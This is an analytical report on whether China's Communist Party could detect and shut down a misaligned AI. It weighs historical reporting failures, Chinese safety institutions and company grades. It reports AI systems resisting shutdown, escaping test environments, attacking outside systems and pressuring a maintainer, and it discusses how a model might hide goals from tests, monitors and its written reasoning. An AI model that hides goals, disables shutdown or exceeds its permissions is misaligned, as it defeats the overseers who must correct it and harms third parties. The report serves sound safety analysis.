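Dwarkesh Patel asked Victor Shih what would make someone at DeepSeek shut down a model. Shih gave the example of a popular Chinese chatbot that starts producing articles and pictures about Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, and whose users post them all over the internet.

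The Party would probably do well at all four steps. It already employs huge numbers of people to look for such content. Shih told Patel that even if a company trained its model to avoid forbidden topics, the Party would want a person to check everything. A censor who saw the posts would have good reason to report them, because superiors could see the same posts and ask why nobody had spoken up. An official wouldn't need technical knowledge to recognise a banned slogan. The company could then switch off the chatbot, which runs on its own servers, and social media platforms could delete the posts.

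The censors would make mistakes, but the Party could tolerate most of them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold for flagging someone. A low threshold catches many harmless people and creates resentment, while a high one misses real threats. For posts about Falun Gong, the Party can set the threshold very low, since it loses little by deleting a few thousand innocent posts.

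### A research model that passes every test

A company could use a model only internally, to write code and run experiments for the next model. That model could pursue a goal its developers did not intend and still pass every test they gave it. No censor would see its work, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI would exempt it because the public couldn't use it.

A misaligned model need not be malicious to hide its goal from its developers. If it understands its situation, it may recognise that they would retrain it if they discovered the goal. Retraining would make it less likely to achieve that goal, whatever it is, so the model has a reason to behave well while they are watching. The developers would then see the same good results as they would from an aligned model.

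Passing a test may be very weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned model would pass the test 99 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one that hides its goal would pass 90 per cent of the time. After the model passes, the developer should still put the chance of misalignment at about 9 per cent. If misaligned models passed only half the time, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

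A model hiding its goal would have to recognise every test and never slip, which would be hard over millions of tasks. Developers can also copy the model, put the copies in thousands of slightly different situations, and look at what is happening inside it, none of which secret police can do with a suspected traitor. Nobody knows how often training produces hidden goals, so they may be rare. But someone has to carry out the checks, and a company in a hurry may see no reason to spend months investigating a model that has passed every test.

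If an engineer does notice something odd, such as a program running on computers that nobody assigned to it, the most likely explanation is an ordinary bug. The company could build a monitor to flag such events, but if the model performs a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will have a thousand false alarms to read every day. If they raise the threshold, they might miss a real warning. The Party usually tolerates false alarms, but that would be much more disruptive here because each one could interrupt research that both the company and the government want.

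If the engineer reports it anyway, managers will weigh the warning against a long list of good test results, which they may believe. Officials above them probably can't judge the dispute, and the company will have told them the model is safe. According to Shih, Xi receives a briefing book of policy options before each meeting and has to pick one. A vague worry from one engineer is unlikely to get into that book.

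The Party would be strongest at the last step, shutting the model down. If the model were still running only in the company's data centres, officials could have the power cut within hours. But they would still have to deal with whatever it had already done, which could mean removing code it had written or fixing a successor it had helped to train.

### An open-weight model altered abroad

The third model behaved well when its Chinese developer published the weights. Someone in another country then downloads it, trains away its safe behaviour and sets it to work on something dangerous. Or they retrain it carelessly for an innocent purpose and give it goals that neither they nor the developer intended.

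Nobody in China would be in a position to notice. The person who altered the model has no duty to tell the developer or the Party. If a foreign government warned Beijing, officials might suspect it of trying to discredit Chinese technology.

Even if they believed the warning, they could do very little. Beijing could order Moonshot to take the Kimi K3 files off the internet and forbid Chinese companies to host them. It could also ask foreign websites to remove their copies, and some might agree. But none of this would affect a copy on a private server in Brazil. The Party's control over Moonshot would not help, because Moonshot cannot control that copy.

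The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Stored at one byte each, K3's parameters would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, so hardly anyone could run the full model at home. But a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the computers. Foreign governments could press the rental firms to stop the model, but this would not be Party control.

Open weights make the first two steps easier. Researchers anywhere can study the model and publish what they find, and most of them have nothing to fear from the Party. If Moonshot had overlooked a hidden goal in K3, a university laboratory abroad might well be the first to find it. By then, however, thousands of people could have copies, which would make the problem much harder to deal with.

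The Party's last real chance to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that she expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She bases this on Xi's July 2026 speech, which called for technical systems to monitor risks and mechanisms to respond to emergencies. But Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, which Schaefer thinks could make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

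Testing before release would help in this case only if it were unusually demanding. Besides checking whether the model refuses to attack a hospital, testers would have to find out what it could do after a stranger had spent a month removing its refusals.

### Warnings that must go up, not out

An engineer at a Chinese company who believed a model was dangerous could tell a manager, the company's Party branch or a government agency. Telling the public would be much riskier, because the authorities often punish people who publicise embarrassing problems, even real ones. The engineer would therefore have to rely on managers or officials who may not want to hear the warning, and would have no safe alternative if one of them blocked it.

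The best evidence on how people in China hide accidents from the government comes from coal mines. China requires a mine's on-site manager to report an accident within an hour, and reports of deadlier accidents go to higher levels of government. Local officials' pay and promotion depend partly on reducing deaths. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) compiles 180 cases in which someone hid an accident or lied about the death toll, drawn from official investigations, court judgments and news reports.

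In 85 per cent of the cases, the culprits tried to hide the accident completely. In the rest, they admitted to the accident but understated the death toll, nearly always by just enough to put the accident in a less serious class. An explosion at the Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 people, but the first report gave 29, one fewer than the number at which the State Council would have investigated.

Local authorities clearly took part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups of mine accidents, or 16.7 per cent. They were involved in only 7 per cent of the cover-ups of accidents with the fewest deaths, but in four of the five where at least 30 people died. The worst accidents threatened the careers of more officials, so more officials had a reason to help hide them. Mine owners also bought the silence of victims' families, typically for two or three times the official compensation. Only 27 per cent of the concealed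 accidents came to light within two days, and 5 per cent took more than a year.

Yang and colleagues could study only the cover-ups that failed, so nobody can tell from their data what share of accidents mines hide, or whether officials are more or less involved in the cover-ups that succeed. But the pattern counts against a plan to control AI by threatening officials. If the Party announced that it would dismiss any official in whose city a model escaped control, officials would have as strong a reason not to report an escape as to prevent one.

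The same study contains some evidence in the Party's favour. Official figures show that deaths per million tons of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If the 2001 figure was accurate and mines had not become safer, they would have been hiding about 98 per cent of deaths in 2019. That is hard to believe, so the government probably did make mining much safer, even though people were lying to it.

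A warning about AI might also reach the top more easily than a warning about a mine. China has thousands of mines but only a handful of companies near the frontier of AI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has met Xi. Shih has spoken to people who lectured to the Politburo, and he says the leaders' questions afterwards are unscripted. Journalists at the state news agency also write confidential reports for officials about problems the public never reads about.

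The central government can also bypass local officials when it cares enough about an issue. During a campaign against smog in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. Beijing responded by sending its own inspection teams. It could also send inspectors to AI companies, but nobody has built a test that detects misalignment as reliably as a working air monitor detects smog.

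### Four past emergencies

Chernobyl is the usual example of a one-party state mishandling a dangerous technology. Drexel and Kelley applied it to Chinese AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They blame Chernobyl on simple safety failures, which "authoritarian crisis bungling" made worse.

The details of the Chernobyl accident fit the four steps closely. Soviet engineers had learned by 1983 that, under some conditions, inserting the control rods into this type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but the warning had not reached the plant's operators. On 26 April 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button with the reactor in such a state, and the surge that followed helped to destroy it.

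Afterwards, the plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact. The authorities began evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion. They told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear power station in Sweden had detected the radiation.

Chernobyl was a Soviet accident, and China has run its own nuclear power stations without a comparable one. A more relevant Chinese case is the outbreak of SARS, a dangerous lung disease. Doctors in Guangdong province saw the first cases in November 2002. At the time, China treated information about a new epidemic as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. On 3 April 2003, the health minister said Beijing had had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 in one military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast the information,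 and it reached the public through the American magazine Time.

The government then reversed course. On 20 April, it removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. It built a hospital in about a week, and by late June it had the outbreak in Beijing under control. The leaders acted effectively once they admitted the problem, but they admitted it only five months after the first cases, and only after Jiang had made his warning public instead of sending it up the chain of command. The authorities detained him the following year, after he wrote to the leadership about the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

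After SARS, China tried to fix the reporting problem by building a computer system that let any hospital report an unusual infection directly to the national disease control centre, without asking local officials. A reformer would recommend something similar for AI. But when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the hospitals mostly deferred to local health officials instead of using the system.

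On 30 December, the eye doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with a disease like SARS. The police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the situation was serious. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later, the government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with a few hours' notice.

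National officials share the blame for this with local ones. Wuhan's mayor said on television that he could not release information without permission from above, and national officials kept quiet for six days after their own closed meeting, even though they had a report and seem to have believed it. The order to lock down Wuhan was extraordinarily forceful, but the mayor said that about five million people had already left the city.

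The case of He Jiankui seems at first to reflect better on Party control. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed that He, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies, and it soon emerged that twins had already been born. The health authorities ordered an investigation the next day. By 29 November, the science ministry had told He to stop his work. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The state did all this without first passing a new law or holding a long public debate.

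But the authorities learned of the project from the press, and their order came too late to undo the editing. Investigators later said that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and had been recruiting couples since March 2017, so the project had run for about 20 months before the government intervened. Several American scientists had known about or suspected his plans and had not alerted the authorities.

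In all four emergencies, the government could act forcefully once it decided to. In three of them, outsiders or the foreign press helped make the problem public. These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so the list would leave out problems that officials reported promptly and fixed quietly. Still, radiation, sick patients and newborn babies are hard to hide for long, whereas a misaligned model that passes its tests may give no comparable sign.

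### What comparisons between countries show

During the pandemic, researchers could compare each government's count of Covid deaths with the rise in deaths from all causes. This gave them a better way to test whether authoritarian governments hide bad news more than other governments do, which a few selected disasters can't show.

*Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) estimates that between 45 and 55 per cent of the 134 governments it covers misreported deaths in 2020 and 2021. These countries reported 5.08 million Covid deaths, but the true number was about 12.47 million. A shortage of tests or doctors did not explain most of the misreporting. Misreporting was worse in countries with a communist legacy and in those with weaker constraints on government. In Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*,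 the researchers say that institutional limits on the executive seem to matter most, although they do not claim to have proved that these limits cause honest reporting.

Misreporting was also worse in countries that held elections during the pandemic. Elected leaders about to face voters have a reason to hide bad news too.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, found that autocracies' apparent success in limiting Covid deaths probably exists only in the official figures. Autocracies reported fewer Covid deaths than democracies, but the gap between official Covid deaths and the total rise in deaths was larger in autocracies, even after adjusting for other likely causes. The gap is an imperfect measure of lying, since it also includes people who died because hospitals were too full to treat their other illnesses.

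The Covid studies measure what governments told the public, but the party-control argument depends on what lower officials tell the leaders. A government can publish false figures while keeping accurate ones for itself. So these studies are good evidence that the Chinese public and other countries might not hear about an AI accident, but weaker evidence that Xi would not. The coal mine cases are more relevant to whether Xi would hear, because local officials deceived their own superiors.

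Research on accidents themselves provides less evidence about types of government. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that countries with many road deaths also tend to have more deaths at work and less safe airlines. Corruption and poor education each predicted a worse record. *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* (Faure and Cáceres Malachowski, 2025) found that politically unstable countries had worse safety records in a worldwide study of air accidents from 1996 to 2022.

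Neither result shows that democracies have fewer accidents. The aviation study may even favour China, which is politically stable. The 92-country study suggests that a government that wants fewer accidents should reduce corruption and be more open. The Party has worked hard to reduce corruption but is unlikely to do much to become more open.

### Open systems fail too

Defenders of the party-control argument can reply that American companies also miss dangers and discourage people from talking about them, and can cite OpenAI as a good example.

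In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. One of the best-funded AI companies in the world therefore failed to detect the attack, even though the agents had not been behaving perfectly to avoid suspicion.

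ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to make sure that people could still monitor advanced AI systems, believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

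OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the dispute without settling it. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to know who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking out, since people unsure of the rules may decide it is safest to say nothing. The researchers said they feared this.

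The United States has more ways for a warning to get out, though its companies are not necessarily more open to bad news than Chinese ones. Hugging Face could complain in public. METR published a detailed report in August. The three researchers posted an open letter naming themselves and their employer, and newspapers covered it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

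Warnings get out more easily in the United States, but forcing anyone to act on them can take a long time. A Chinese engineer who posted a similar letter would risk much more than a job. But the California suit came four months after the attack, and the attorney general still has to persuade a court.

### How quickly the Party could act, and on what

The Party can stop a company without asking a court or a legislature, which is a great advantage. Officials halted Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. According to Shih, Xi's decisions "basically become law", and a senior official who delays carrying them out can expect to be purged. If Xi learned that a model in a Chinese data centre was trying to escape, officials could shut the data centre down overnight. An American president trying to do the same might face lawyers, lobbyists and a dispute over legal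 authority.

This could matter a great deal if a model were improving quickly and a few days made the difference. It would matter most if the danger were obvious and the model were still in one place.

A leader who can stop a company without going to court can also order it to carry on. If engineers at DeepSeek shut down an important model because they were worried about it, and Xi was persuaded that they were overreacting, he could order them to restart it and they would have nobody to appeal to. Being able to act quickly also makes it easier for Xi to act on a mistake, which gives the people around him a reason to be certain before they go to him.

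An order to stop a misaligned model would work only if the Party knew which model it was and where every copy was running, including any on rented computers. The Party would also need to know whether the model had helped to train or modify other systems, and whether other companies had trained models on its outputs. Finally, it would need to know that its shutdown method would work on a system that might resist. The operators at Chernobyl wrongly assumed that their shutdown method would work on the reactor.

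At present, officials would have to get nearly all of this information from the company. That is enough for a chatbot that spreads banned content, since anyone can see the problem, but it doesn't help with an altered copy of an open-weight model on a foreign server. The Party has the power to halt an internal research model, but using it depends on an engineer noticing something odd, deciding that it isn't a bug, and being willing to tell a superior who would rather not know.

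The Party could improve its odds of detecting and stopping a misaligned model without becoming less authoritarian. It could require companies to report strange behaviour in internal models, and put technically skilled inspectors who report directly to Beijing inside the largest laboratories. It could also promise not to punish people who raise false alarms. The hardest part would be getting engineers to believe that promise, because they know that police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan.

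## How Chinese developers handle safety and how their models behave

Chinese officials depend mostly on the companies to tell them when a model is dangerous, so it matters a lot how thoroughly the companies check. The leading Chinese developers publish far less about safety than the leading American ones, although several began to publish more in the autumn of 2026. How much they test in private is much less clear. Their models have misbehaved in tests, but the most serious incidents known so far involved American models.

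### Pledges

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework setting the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their commitments. Companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

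In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic safety pledge organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Companies restated the pledge at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, meaning catastrophic dangers from the most capable models. DeepSeek did not join this second round.

Its absence doesn't prove that DeepSeek ignores these risks. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how good the tests were or what they found.

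The same alliance has persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. All of these pledges are voluntary, and so is some of the testing. *ChinAI #351* reports that CAICT, the state-linked institute behind the domestic pledge, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. A company that expected a bad result could choose not to register.

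### China's safety institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It began in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

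Its members include people with access to the government, such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Some of them have worried about catastrophic risks for years. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, but that the experts could use their new standing to influence policy at home.

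Some members do test models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a lower "yellow line" and a higher "red line". A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

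For example, a model that could copy itself to another computer with detailed help might cross a yellow line, and one that could do so unaided while evading its operators might cross a red line. The laboratory tested recent models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line, though some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception. Models have improved enormously since then, so these results are reassuring only about the models of that time.

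The red lines set a level of danger at which a developer should stop, which China's binding rules do not. But the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot adopt them. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line that equal progress would make on a graph. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says he has funded serious safety research, but that some of the results are doubtful. It finds no fundamental difference between the laboratory's supposedly safe-by-design model, SafeWork-R1, and models that other developers train in the ordinary way.

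Concordia AI publishes regular surveys of AI safety in China, including one for 2026, and runs a platform that monitors frontier models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform's first report, which covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a second version of the platform in July 2026. The platform runs the same tests on Chinese and foreign models, so it is a better basis for comparing them than the companies' own reports.

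China still has no public body that does what AISI does in Britain. The British and American governments ran the most detailed government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The Chinese government may have run its own in secret, since the Ministry of State Security takes part in AI testing, but secret tests don't reassure other countries.

### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark runs, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded each company in six areas, and the overall score is the average, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table also gives the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety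 Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
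| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies scored well above the three Chinese ones, but Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI, and France's Mistral came last. All three Chinese scores fell from the winter edition. DeepSeek's fell by more than half, but the falls for Zhipu and Alibaba are small enough that a new panel member or a change in the questions might explain them.

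The index mostly grades companies on what they publish. Its experts look for evidence such as reports of tests for dangerous capabilities, a written safety framework, a whistleblowing policy and research on controlling advanced AI. If DeepSeek tested whether its models could copy themselves and kept the results private, it would get no more credit than a company that had never considered the risk. A company can fill some of the gaps by answering the institute's survey. Zhipu answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

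The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It gave the experts background on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by American and European habits. But some of the questions favour Western companies. One is whether a company has reported to a process set up by the G7, to which China does not belong, and another is whether it has signed a European code of practice.

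The "current harms" grades depend less on paperwork because they include models' performance on safety tests, such as whether they refuse harmful requests. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta. The experts praised Alibaba for disclosing how often its models show misaligned behaviour. So the gap between the better Chinese companies and the American leaders is smaller when the experts assess models rather than documents, though DeepSeek did poorly on both.

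The lack of a published safety framework matters in itself, because outsiders can notice when a company breaks one. None of the three Chinese companies had one, so Zhipu had still not kept its Seoul promise to publish one two years later. American companies can rewrite their frameworks, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

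The experts were harshest about existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. They wrote that the Chinese companies leave this entirely to the government, and one expert called this "complete passivity". This weakens the party-control argument, because the companies that are supposed to warn officials seem to be waiting for officials to tell them which dangers to look for.

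China Economic Review (2026) reports a similar finding in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by the day of release. The 3.6% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, since a minor variant of an old model may not need its own tests. Still, the public had very little information about the safety of these models when they were released.

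### More openness in late 2026

Several companies changed their practices soon after these assessments. Tencent, which the index does not cover, announced in November 2026 that it would publish the weights of its new Hy4 model with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026) reports that the card ran to 81 pages and included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

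Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). This makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing requests more easily than they can teach it a skill it never learned.

Moonshot reportedly reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the reduction can't have been very large, given how well the model did in AISI's hacking tests.

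These steps are recent, and a company that publishes one good report may not publish another. But they suggest that Chinese companies may take frontier risks seriously without the state forcing them to. Foreign customers may want evidence of safety, and some founders seem worried themselves. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points to a DeepSeek paper in which Liang Wenfeng and his co-authors warn that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has called for international cooperation on self-improving AI.

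Others in the industry draw the opposite lesson. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that Americans were debating, and said developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". A company that did this would learn about a danger by building a system that poses it. Xu also acknowledged a need for balance.

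### How Chinese models have behaved

In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI published an unusually frank assessment of a Chinese model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash acting as an agent. In one evaluation, after a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

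Fangcun's researchers attribute the model's behaviour to its drive to finish the task, which the shutdown would have interrupted, so it may not have been trying to preserve itself. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The coding model that rewrites its own tests makes a similar mistake.

V4.1 Flash did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models on several of the tests. An instruction that cuts the failures from 39 per cent to 2 per cent is a useful safeguard, but someone has to remember to give it. Even failing in 2 per cent of shutdowns could be a serious problem for a very popular model.

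The model often seemed to detect the test, so the rates in real use could be higher or lower. It might behave better because it is being observed, or disable the software more readily because nothing real is at stake. Fangcun funded its own work and used DeepSeek's public service, which makes the assessment more credible than one DeepSeek had paid for. The assessment also shows that a Chinese group can publish embarrassing findings about one of the country's most admired companies, at least when the subject isn't politically sensitive.

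In October 2026, Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deceptive AI, reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. The finding is evidence that a Chinese model can think of this strategy, but not that any model has used it successfully.

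In August 2026, the American security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had left a test environment during a hacking test, which the firm ran on a framework that AISI had built. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that K3 did not try to break into any other company's systems. Frontier Security's chief executive complained that K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model". This complaint is mainly about misuse, since a perfectly obedient model without guardrails would also help a criminal.

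Alibaba has also had an incident in which an agent acted without permission. The AI Safety Index took it into account but judged that Alibaba had handled it properly.

American models did worse things in the same year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta also reported a breach. In a separate British test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

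This doesn't show that Chinese models are better aligned. The best American models are better at hacking, so they are more likely to succeed when they try something they shouldn't. American companies and their outside testers probably look harder for misbehaviour, and they tell the public more. OpenAI's attack would have been hard to hide because it had a victim. If DeepSeek's internal agents did something similar on DeepSeek's own computers, people outside the company might never hear of it.

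The American incidents show that a high safety score doesn't guarantee a safe model. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the index, and their models were involved in the worst incidents. The scores are still useful, because a company that tests and reports is more likely to find and fix problems. But they measure a company's practices, and a careful company with a very capable model may face more danger than a careless one with a weak model.

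### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

Chinese developers have to train their public chatbots to avoid or distort some subjects. Some people worry that this makes the models better at deception in general. A model that has learned what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but is rewarded for answering as though it hadn't, is being trained to contradict what it has learned. If that skill carried over to other subjects, a model with a hidden goal would be better at concealing it, and the Party's censorship would have made AI harder for the Party to control.

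The idea is plausible because training on a narrow task can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. But the experiment tested training on insecure code, and training a model to censor may not have the same effect.

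Much censorship is open refusal rather than deception. When a chatbot says that a subject is beyond its scope and suggests another, the user knows that it is withholding an answer. American models do much the same when someone asks how to make illegal drugs. DeepSeek's chatbot comes closer to lying when it says that it has no "verified" information about Tiananmen. So the worry about deception applies mainly to models that learn to state falsehoods or feign ignorance, and less to those that learn to refuse.

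One comparison of open-weight models counts against the simplest version of the claim, that censored models lie more. Zhipu's GLM-5 deceived in 14.5 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The only American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, deceived in 46.77 and 58.65 per cent of cases.

On these numbers, a Chinese model can deceive less often than an American one despite its training in censorship. The effect of that training is unclear, because GLM-5 is also newer and much larger than either GPT-OSS model, and its developers trained it differently in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't measure how convincingly the models deceive. A model that rarely lies could still lie very convincingly, which is what a developer should fear from one with a hidden goal.

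LieCraft comes closer to measuring skill at deception. In this game, several models work together while some of them have hidden roles and try to avoid discovery. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the best of the Chinese models. If censorship made models much better at lying, a Chinese model would probably have ranked first.

Censorship might still have made Qwen a slightly better liar than it would otherwise have been, even if it remained worse at lying than the American models. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o were generally more capable than the Chinese models of their time, and capable models tend to be good at games. All of these models are now old, and lying in a game whose rules call for it may have little to do with lying to one's developers.

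The third study, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), examined censorship in DeepSeek's model by comparing its written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning, but the model then left it out of the answer or rephrased it.

This is the best evidence that censorship can train a model to separate what it works out from what it says. But the concealment was easy to detect, because anyone who read the model's reasoning could see what its answer left out. A developer looking for a hidden goal would likewise find it more easily if the model wrote it in its reasoning.

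However, if a chatbot shows its reasoning to the public, censors will object to forbidden material there too, and the company may train the model to leave it out. The model might then learn to reach the same answers without writing down the steps that would be penalised. Engineers who rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour would have less warning. This seems a more plausible danger than censorship making models skilled at deception, but none of the three studies tested for it.

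None of them compares two copies of the same model, one trained in censorship and one not. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply with an open-weight model. They could train one copy to deny knowledge of certain historical events, a second to refuse openly to discuss them, and a third to answer honestly, then test all three for deception on topics unrelated to politics. If the first copy lied more often or more skilfully than the others, its censorship training would be the likely cause.

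## How a Chinese AGI could destabilise relations between states

Even if a Chinese AGI did what Party officials told it and stopped when they said so, other governments would still have to decide how to respond, and some responses could lead to a war that nobody wanted. The same is true of an American AGI.

War is destructive, so governments in a dispute should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, James Fearon argued that they sometimes fail because a state that is growing stronger can't reliably promise not to take advantage of its strength later, or because both sides overestimate their chances of winning. He found it less convincing that wars happen because some things, such as a holy site, can't be divided, as does Delaney in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*

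### Striking before it is too late

Suppose two countries, A and B, are in a dispute over something worth 100 points to each. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning and would lose 20 points in the war whatever the outcome, so each could expect to gain 30 points. But A will have an AGI in two years, and after that B would have only a one in ten chance of winning. B could then expect to lose 10 points by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever A offered. A could promise now to give B 40 points later, which is more than B could expect from fighting today. But nothing would force A to keep that promise, so B might attack at once.

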